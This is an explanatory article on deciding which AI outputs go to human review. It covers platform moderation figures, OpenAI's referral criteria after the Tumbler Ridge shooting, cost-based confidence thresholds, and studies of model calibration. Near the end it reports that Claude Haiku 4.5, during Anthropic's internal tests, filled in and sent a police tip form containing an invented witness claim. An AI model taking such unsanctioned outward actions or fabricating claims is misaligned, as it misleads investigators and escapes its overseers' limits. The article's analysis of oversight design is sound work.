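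Companies report child sexual abuse far more often than planned violence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists more than 2.6 million reports from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025, all sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but there is no such general duty for threats of violence, so each company sets its own threshold.

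Content flagged by a hash match can still need human review. In 2021 an American appeals court ruled that police should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google had reported because of a hash match, since no Google employee had viewed them.

### Why context decides

| Content | Who usually decides first | What a reviewer may need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | Software, by matching | Whether the match is correct |
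| Spam | Software, from patterns such as 5,000 identical messages in an hour | Whether a bulk sender is legitimate, if it appeals |
| Threats | Software flags, a person decides | Whether the writer means it and can reach the target |
| Self-harm | Software offers a helpline, and a person may assess urgent cases | Whether the writer is in danger now, recovering, or worried about a friend |
| Satire | A person, if software or a user flags it | Whose opinion the post mocks |
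| Reclaimed slurs | A person, if software or a user flags them | Who is speaking, and to whom |
| Violence in the news | A person, for disputed footage | Whether the post documents an attack or celebrates it |

Software does well in the first two rows because the evidence is in the file or the account's behaviour. In the other rows, the same words or pictures can be harmless or dangerous depending on facts outside the post. In 2016 Facebook removed a Norwegian writer's post containing the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, and restored it only after public protest.

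A person without the right background can miss the context too. In a case that Meta's Oversight Board decided in 2022, an Instagram account had listed Arabic slurs for gay and effeminate men to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it after another report, and then restored it again. A trigger for slurs should therefore send the post to someone who knows the dialect and the community rather than to the general queue.

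People do not always see context better than software does. Meta (2026) describes an account takeover that its AI stopped by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each change alone would have looked harmless to a reviewer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals with chatbot risks that emerge only over time. A moderator who receives one flagged message from such a conversation may have less context than the software that flagged it, so the queue should include the surrounding messages.

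### How much do platforms automate?

The share of moderation decisions attributed to humans in the EU's database varies widely by platform. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X reported almost all of its own as manual. They consider X's entries implausible because they imply that X handled nearly all these posts by hand on the day users created them. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their transparency reports but didn't classify a single decision in the database as fully automated. The figures therefore depend as much on how companies fill in the form as on who made each decision.

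Platforms also report how well their software performs. Precision is the share of flagged items that break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches. Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall, so its software missed nearly half of the rule-breaking items, leaving them for users to report or human moderators to find. TikTok reported 97.6% precision. If that rate applied to all its automated decisions in the database, about 3.7 million of them were wrong in six months.

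Comparable figures for different kinds of content are much scarcer. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements and 0.15% for users' content. The second figure is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently, so it is weak evidence that the software misses nearly everything. Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage measures how often Meta noticed the ads first, and human moderators may still have decided to remove some of them.

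Appeals also reveal moderation errors. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The Act forbids purely automated rulings on these complaints. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People appeal mainly when they think the platform was wrong, so neither figure is the error rate for all decisions.

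### Meta's plan to automate more

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, wherever the AI consistently outperformed existing methods. It plans to use AI for repetitive reviews of graphic content and for areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People will still play a key role in the highest-risk decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta will also rely less on outside contractors.

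Language models have taken over roughly half of the requests that used to go to Meta's human moderators, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta aims to exceed 90% for some content types by the end of 2026. It says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

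Some of Meta's staff disagree. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describes employees telling the Guardian that the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and that "skeleton teams" have lost a third to a half of their members. They also say that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points to its test results and appeals process.

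Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy in one language or category gets worse. Suppose English accounts for 90% of human moderators' mistakes. A model that made 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in every other language would still make 13% fewer overall. Meta would need to publish results by language and type of content to answer its critics.

Meta's other main figure has a similar weakness. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million, and a percentage of everything users post doesn't show what share of the removals was wrong.

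Meta also trained the models on human reviewers' past decisions, including those on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If people review only a small share of content, Meta will have fewer recent decisions for teaching models to recognize new slurs or jokes. Having people review a random sample in each language would supply some of those decisions.

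### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed it and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

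On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shootings (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI's published rule, quoted in CP24 (2026), was that the company might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account.

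OpenAI had reasons for setting a high threshold. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, describes a summer 2025 meeting where staff reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. The company was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to report far more, while its lawyers argued for more privacy. OpenAI also worried that unannounced police visits would distress young people and their families.

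Two other cases show how fine the distinctions were. OpenAI told the police about a Tennessee student who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting, but it didn't report a Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting for hours and uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of his school. Employees know of no violence by the Texas teenager since then, but nobody could have known that when the company decided not to report him.

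O'Leary's letter set out looser criteria. Reviewers now recognise that someone may be dangerous even if they haven't discussed a target, a means or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June without referring it. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

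According to the letter, the work with experts dates to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun to loosen the criteria before the shooting. If so, reviewing recent bans under the new criteria might have led OpenAI back to the account in time. Canada later asked OpenAI to re-examine its old flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). Any organisation that loosens its criteria for reporting a danger should re-examine old cases without being asked, at least the serious ones.

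It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that local police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. The police might have taken no further action after seeing the chats, but they already knew about the guns, and a referral would have told them about the fantasies too.

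Canadian ministers were dissatisfied. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". After the letter, he told BetaKit that he had yet to see a detailed plan (*Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman later apologised, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits.

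In September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that no court has tested the claims and that the duty to warn, which is central to the case, has never applied to an AI company. California's courts have recognised a related duty for psychotherapists since 1976, but OpenAI's reviewers, unlike therapists, did not know the person and had only the account to go on.

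OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is at least 27 times the earlier yearly rate. OpenAI hasn't published how many of the people it referred were dangerous or how many the police cleared. Its first safety report is due in early 2027.

One of the two cases OpenAI cited as a success is still in dispute. A Brazilian farmer who allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that OpenAI's own reviewers would have considered essential.

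The company has also added responses other than a ban or a call to the police. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. OpenAI also notifies parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. These options are useful in a case like the Texan one because a reviewer who is unsure can now do something other than call the police or stay silent.

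### The cost of sending more to people

More human review means that more strangers read private conversations. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that few people would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot (*OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot, including people it could have steered towards help. OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring suicidal users to the police, according to Mint's 2025 article *Think twice before typing!*

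False reports are unavoidable when real danger is so rare. Suppose that 500 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning violence, and that a detector flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Reviewers would see 450 dangerous users and about 50,000 harmless ones. If they refer 80% of the first group and 1% of the second, the police hear about 360 dangerous people and 500 harmless ones. Looser criteria that raised those shares to 90% and 3% would add 45 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how the police respond, since a phone call does much less harm to an innocent family than armed officers at the door.

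Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that automatic reporting of child abuse images had already caught parents who photographed their child in the bath. In 2021 Google reported a San Francisco father who had photographed his son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore his account. Google's reviewers had also looked at the photos, so human review doesn't prevent such errors if the reviewer sees only the image.

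Delay matters most for threats and self-harm, where a correct decision can come too late. The platform therefore has to decide what happens to a post while it waits for review. Hiding a suspected threat for an hour usually does little harm, but hiding footage of a police shooting for that long may keep it from the public when people most need to see it. A platform could leave such footage up behind a warning until a moderator has looked at it.

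Moderation can also cause moderators severe psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators over psychological harm from the work. In a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta and its former contractor Sama, a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Those who sue are probably worse affected than the average moderator, so these diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is across the profession.

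The best argument for Meta's decision to give AI the repetitive graphic material is that nobody needs to watch the same beheading 200 times to establish that it breaks the rules. However, as software takes over the spam and the easy cases, a larger share of the human queue may be disturbing. A moderator who used to see ten violent videos among 400 posts might now see 40 among 100. Managers should therefore limit each person's exposure to such material, as well as the number of items they review.

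## When can a confidence score decide what to escalate?

A platform that leaves low-scoring posts up and a publisher that releases founding years rated above 90% have both had to choose a threshold. The right threshold depends on what a review costs and what a released error costs. An organisation that knows both costs and has accurate scores can calculate it with a one-line formula.

### Deriving the threshold

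Let c_l be the cost of a review, c_w the cost of a released error, and p the chance that the output is right. Releasing the output costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, because an error costs c_w and happens with probability 1 − p. Escalating it costs c_l if the reviewer corrects every error. Escalation is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, so the organisation should escalate when

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

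Suppose a review costs the invented publisher $3 and a wrong founding year costs it $60. The confidence threshold is then 1 − 3/60, or 95%. At 95% confidence, one release in 20 causes a $60 error, which averages $3 per release, the same as a review.

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) weighted the consequences of the machine's decisions and allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing. Later researchers usually credit the rule to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Fellegi and Sunter's two cut-offs for matching records are closely related, but they are based on limits on error rates instead of weighted consequences.

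The rule can work even if the scores aren't exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with an 80% threshold, a true chance of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%. But errors near the threshold can change the decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the scores shifts the threshold by the same amount, and that the resulting loss grows with the bias. If the publisher's scores are four points too high, its 95% threshold works like a 91% threshold.

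The rule also applies to the choice between the publisher's two invented thresholds for routine facts. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% sent 700 more facts to editors and caught 50 more errors. The extra reviews cost $2,100 and the errors would have cost $3,000, so the higher threshold is worthwhile.

That result assumes that editors catch every error they see. If their catch rate is only q, some errors survive review, so escalating costs c_l + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × c_w, and the rule becomes

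p < 1 − c_l / (q × c_w)

If editors catch only half the errors, the confidence threshold for reviewing a founding year falls from 95% to 90%, because each review is worth half as much. In the example of the 700 extra facts, editors would catch 25 errors instead of 50. The review would save $1,500 but cost $2,100, so the publisher should keep the lower threshold.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a correct output into a wrong one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for small AI models that hand difficult tasks to larger ones. The larger model starts again and is right with a fixed probability, and the threshold is that probability minus c_l/c_w. This threshold also applies to an editor who ignores the draft and writes a new sentence. If that editor is right 99% of the time, the threshold cannot exceed 99%, however serious an error is, because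 above that level the editor is more likely to be wrong than the AI. Editors who change only what a source contradicts should add far fewer errors.

### A threshold too high to verify

If a review costs $3 and a wrong accusation would cost the publisher $6,000, the threshold for the accusation is 1 − 3/6,000, or 99.95%. The table applies the rule to three kinds of statement, with the same review cost and invented error costs. Its last column uses the statistical rule of thumb that after n checks without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

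| Invented statement | Cost of an error | Threshold if editors catch every error | Threshold if they catch half | Error-free checks needed to support the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | $60 | 95% | 90% | About 60 |
| Ownership | $600 | 99.5% | 99% | About 600 |
| Accusation | $6,000 | 99.95% | 99.9% | About 6,000 |

The publisher can collect 60 checked founding years in a morning. It produces only 200 accusations a month, so collecting 6,000 would take two and a half years, and it will probably have changed its model by then. A single error would raise the number needed. If reading an accusation takes 20 minutes and costs $12, the threshold drops to 99.8%, which still requires about 1,500 error-free checks.

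We can therefore read a category rule as a threshold that no measured confidence can meet. The model might be right about 99.97% of accusations, but nobody could show this in time to use the result. Ownership claims are a borderline case. The Aldmoor sentence, rated 93%, falls far short of 99.5%.

Some category rules are based on law rather than cost. If a statute allows only a physician to deny care, the insurer needs a physician to make that decision even when the confidence score is perfect.

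### What do models do by default?

An organisation could let the model do the calculation and decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on four kinds of decision for which they had records of what people did: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

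Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a statistic, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the statistic and fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its default threshold, the point where it escalates half the time.

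GPT-5-mini had the lowest figure of the eight models, at 53%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had figures above 100%, which means their fitted escalation rates stayed above 50% even when a prediction was certain. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. Several models escalated more often at some higher accuracies than at lower ones, so a single number describes them only roughly.

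The researchers then removed the statistic to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had when the statistic was 90%, they inferred an estimate of 90%. On this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The inference is indirect because it assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the statistic.

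Large overestimates and underestimates of accuracy can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. The publisher should therefore check calibration separately for founding years, ownership and quotations.

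Stating the costs helped, mostly when combined with more reasoning. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its confidence is below 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
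| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen made better predictions but escalated less, so it acted too often. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini got about one decision in eight wrong.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, meaning they trained it further on examples, using worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the statistic, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The fine-tuned model followed the cost rule in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about films, which the training examples did not cover.

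That success depended on the supplied statistic. When the researchers removed it, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two tasks they retested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, typically 75% to 85%. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure mattered most, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. Ordinary software can compare a measured accuracy with 95%, so a publisher that has measured its model's accuracy hardly needs a fine-tuned model for that step, but getting an accurate p for each statement is difficult.

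### Training a detector to predict mistakes

Bachar and colleagues estimate p by training a second, much simpler model on the first one's past mistakes. Their moderation model must answer each question about a post with one of four digits, which stand for no, yes, inconclusive evidence and inconclusive definition. The second model uses the probabilities that the moderation model assigned to the possible answers, the confidence it stated on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether it gave one of the two inconclusive answers. The researchers fitted the second model to about 3,500 text decisions and 800 video decisions for which they knew the right answer.

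The probabilities were the most useful signal for most models, and removing the stated confidence raised the estimated cost by roughly 5% to 15%. Bachar and colleagues left out signals from step-by-step reasoning because reasoning made the models more confident without making that confidence more accurate. Reasoning may help a model apply a cost ratio to a known accuracy, as it did for Qwen and GPT-5-mini, but worsen the model's own estimate of that accuracy.

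The inconclusive answers are useful because they call for different remedies. If evidence is missing, as when a video has no transcript, the post goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy doesn't cover the case, somebody has to rewrite the policy. The Aldmoor sentence could have either problem. An editor can look up who holds the other 52% of Tarn, but if the publisher has never defined "owns", similar sentences will come back to the editor every month until it does.

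On the text set, the detector had a lower estimated cost than the best single signal for all seven models tested. GPT-4o mini got 150 of its roughly 900 decisions wrong, and the number of those errors that reached people can be calculated from the published accuracy scores. The single signal escalated 331 decisions, including 117 errors, while the detector escalated 148, including 105 errors. The detector therefore missed 12 more errors but reduced the number of correct decisions sent for review from 214 to 43.

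However, the reported fall in cost from $132 to $38 is too large, because the formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It leaves the caught error out of the cost of missed errors and then subtracts its cost again. With each error counted once, the detector costs about 43% less than the single signal, but only about 7% less than releasing every decision unreviewed.

Releasing everything does so well because Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. At that ratio, the cost rule releases anything with more than a 36% chance of being right. With the publisher's $3 reviews and $60 errors, the cost ranking of the same two queues would reverse, with the single signal at about $2,970 and the detector at about $3,140, if reviewers caught every error they saw. Checking all 900 decisions would cost less than either, at $2,700. A company that adopts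 such a detector has to reset its threshold for its own costs before it can tell whether the detector saves money.

The results on videos were mixed. Escalations fell from 107 to 80 for GPT-4o mini and from 72 to 38 for GPT-4o, out of about 300 decisions each. For three open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.2 11B, the detector saved nothing compared with the best single signal. With Qwen3-32B, its estimated cost was $47, more than the $42 for releasing everything, even though the formula favours the detector. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, escalations fell from 90 to 20, but the detector was worse than a single signal at ranking right decisions above wrong ones. Fewer escalations are therefore weak evidence of a better detector. The models tested are now old, and a newer one would need its own labelled mistakes.

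### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on past examples may have worked by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a way to account for this with models that judge which of two AI answers people would prefer. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.

The method starts with a sample that people have already judged, usually 500 comparisons. It sets a very strict confidence threshold, such as 99.9%, and counts how often the model disagrees with people when its confidence is above that threshold. It uses that count to calculate a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit exceeds what the target allows.

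The caution makes a difference in small samples. Suppose the publisher wants at most 5% errors among released facts, accepts a 10% risk of missing that target, and has 200 sampled facts that score above a threshold. The threshold would pass the test with five errors but fail with six, even though six in 200 is only 3%, because a true error rate of 5% would produce six or fewer errors more than one time in ten.

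Jung and colleagues repeated their experiment on 1,000 random splits of a set of real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%.

| How they set the threshold | Share of comparisons the models judged | Share of runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Took GPT-4's confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chose the lowest threshold that worked for GPT-4 in the sample | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Used the cautious limit, with cheaper models first | 63.2% | 91.0% |

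Taking the scores at face value almost never worked, because GPT-4 was overconfident. The cautious method met its target about as often as promised, but it left more than a third of the comparisons for people to judge. Those were also the harder ones, since human judges agreed with the majority 82% of the time on them, against 90% on the comparisons the models judged.

Part of the improvement came from a better confidence score. The researchers asked the model the same question several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. If the simulated people disagreed, confidence fell. For GPT-4 on one set of questions, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 points to 10.

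The guarantee holds only if the sample resembles the cases that come later. Jung and colleagues tested a mild mismatch by setting thresholds on answers from one group of AI models and applying them to answers from another. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time, though it judged slightly fewer comparisons. A publisher that moved from British filings to Brazilian ones would face a much larger change.

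The method also relies on agreement tending to rise with confidence. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) added 500 examples to one of the original tests and found that agreement doesn't always rise. If it dips at high confidence, the search can stop there and leave people with more to review than necessary. Jin and colleagues trained a small network to rank likely agreements above likely disagreements, and their version met its targets more often.

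A more serious limitation for the publisher is that the guarantee covers released items as a group. Suppose the publisher released 7,000 routine facts that were 99% accurate and 200 accusations that were 70% accurate. Overall accuracy would be 98.2%, which meets a 98% target, but 60 of the accusations would be false. The publisher would need a separate sample and guarantee for accusations, and 500 examples are too few to support a target of 99.95%.

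### Errors that scores don't reveal

A confidence threshold can't catch an error the model is confident about. If a news article about a fraud conviction names "James Carter" and the publisher's AI links the article to a different James Carter, every word will match the source and the score may be 99%. Shaikh simulated such cases by giving some wrong answers the same signals as right ones. When 30% of wrong answers had those signals, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of escalated items also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager who watched only the queue length would have thought results were improving.

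Shaikh also proves that, with the cost-minimising threshold, bad estimates add at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the estimated and the true chance of being right. With a three-point gap, that limit is $1.80 per item if an error costs $60, and $180 if a mistaken accusation costs $6,000. Shaikh concludes that better calibration is worth more than a cleverer decision rule.

Besides being calibrated, the detector must give lower scores to the facts that are wrong. If 98% of the publisher's routine facts are right, a detector that rates each one 98% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the right facts from the wrong ones. In a small test with real models, Shaikh had a coding model attempt 257 programming tasks and estimated its chance of success from its word-by-word probabilities. Given one success and one failure, the estimate was higher for the success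 about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The same test gives a reason not to use a stronger model in place of a human reviewer. The small model failed 97 tasks, and the larger model that took over also failed 43 of them. The same difficulty may cause two models to fail, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

A confidence score may fail to flag errors on unfamiliar material. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes cases where the evidence is ambiguous from cases unlike anything in the training data. A model may be unsure about ambiguous cases but confident and wrong about unfamiliar ones. The survey describes a separate filter that compares each input with the training data before it reaches the model. The publisher could use a simpler version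 and send an editor the first 200 statements from any new country, language or type of filing, whatever their scores.

The cost rule also leaves out any harm that nobody has priced. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of a moderation error on the revenue a company loses when dissatisfied customers leave. On that measure, a threat that stays online costs nothing if its target keeps using the service. Similarly, if the publisher falsely accuses a shopkeeper who can't afford a lawyer, the shopkeeper may lose customers, but the error never appears in the publisher's accounts. The publisher can add an amount for such harm, but the figure will be a judgement about what it owes other people, and that can be hard to see when the resulting threshold looks precise.

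An average cost can also hide a rare, large loss. The $6,000 might represent one $600,000 lawsuit for every 100 false accusations. A large publisher could afford that, but a small one might close after the first lawsuit, so it should review accusations that the formula would not escalate.

### Do category rules waste reviews?

The main objection to category rules is that they send people easy cases along with hard ones. Suppose 190 of the publisher's 200 monthly accusations are correct. Editors would then spend about 63 hours a month confirming them, and the publisher's count of unnecessary escalations wouldn't include those reviews, because a rule requires them.

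Reviewing every claim is worth the cost only in some categories. At $12 each, reviewing all 200 accusations costs $2,400 and could prevent ten errors worth $60,000. Catching even one of the ten would save more than the reviews cost. Reviewing all 7,000 routine facts would cost $21,000 to prevent 140 errors worth $8,400. It therefore makes sense to review every accusation, but for routine facts such as founding years, a confidence score can pick out the few hundred most worth checking.

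The objection is stronger within a category. Perhaps 120 of the accusations only report convictions from a court's published records, and an editor adds little by reading them. Letting the high-scoring ones skip review is risky, because a report that names the wrong James Carter would also score high. Narrowing the category with facts that software can verify is safer. A report of a conviction could skip review if the name, birth date and case number all match the court record and the wording follows an approved template. The publisher would then measure this smaller group's error rate separately.

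Scores and categories also work well together. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate one for each class the model can assign. The publisher can do the same with its own categories, requiring a score of 95% for founding years and 99.5% for simple ownership statements, and mandatory review for every accusation. An accusation with a low score could also go to a senior editor or get a second reading, but no score would exempt an accusation from review.

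## How is a trigger list written and tested before launch?

A rule that sends every accusation to an editor works only if people and software can recognise accusations. Many are obvious, but "The finance director left a week before the auditors found the gap" accuses the director without using an accusing word. Before the publisher lets any statement go out unread, it needs to know whether its editors classify sentences like this the same way and how many the trigger detector misses.

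### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* explains that the framework starts with limits on the agent's powers, including the tools and data it can reach. The company then defines the checkpoints where a person must approve. This order saves work because an agent that can't send email needs no trigger for email.

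The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026 for every financial institution it supervises. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they take effect in two stages. By October 2027, a bank needs an inventory of its AI uses that names the people accountable. By October 2028, it also needs to have testing, monitoring and human control in place. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that basic policies are enough for uses such as proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stronger controls.

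The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2025) told banks in its earlier draft to rate each AI use by its impact, complexity and reliance. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that reliance covers both the AI's autonomy and the degree of human oversight. A bank might therefore lower a system's rating by adding a reviewer, but the lower rating is justified only if the reviewer catches errors. MAS plans a further consultation on AI agents in 2027. Pan's opinion piece in The Business Times mentions a more detailed MAS framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, on how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them to a person.

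MAS holds banks accountable for AI that outside companies supply, so a Singapore bank that used the invented publisher's profiles in loan decisions might well ask to see the publisher's trigger list.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, advises organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and to involve assessors who weren't front-line developers of the system. Of the three sources, NIST's is the most useful on testing, MAS's on inventories and owners, and Singapore's agent framework on where an agent must stop. An organisation still has to choose its own sample sizes and decide how many misses it will accept.

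### List every output and its external effect

Besides the 10,000 statements, the publisher's AI produces other outputs. The table lists some invented examples and the person who is responsible for each decision.

| What the AI produces | Effect outside the publisher | Can the publisher undo it? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement in a profile | Readers see it, and clients' databases copy it overnight | Only on its own website | Managing editor |
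| An alert that a company has a new owner | 300 clients receive an email | No | Head of data |
| The removal of a statement | A warning about a company disappears | Yes, but a client may already have lent it money | Managing editor |
| A paid request to a company register | Money leaves the account | No | Finance manager |
| A message through a company's web form | A stranger receives it in the publisher's name | No | Head of legal |

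The owner sets the rule and accepts the remaining risk, even if other people do the reviewing. Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. The owner can write that explanation in one sentence next to the trigger. If nobody can write it, the trigger may not be worth keeping.

The list should also include the detector's own labels, since "routine fact" lets a sentence go out unread.

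Effects that occur while the AI is still working are the easiest to overlook. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, Claude filled in and sent the tip form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). In the tip, Claude claimed to remember somebody "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page hadn't described a suspect.

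Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and sending destructive content, but the company acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, so a trigger that looked for deceptive intent would probably have missed the false tip. A rule that held every message to an outsider for review would have stopped it.

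The tip ended up in the website's spam and never reached the investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But the spam filter belonged to the police, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it. Anthropic found the tip only on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. They called the delay "unacceptable".

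### Define each category

The word "accusation" alone leaves editors to guess where the category ends. The publisher's entry could read:

- Definition: a statement that an identifiable person or organisation broke a law or professional rule, or acted dishonestly.
- Include: charges, lawsuits, fines and investigations; accusations inside quotations; hints, such as a resignation placed next to a missing sum.
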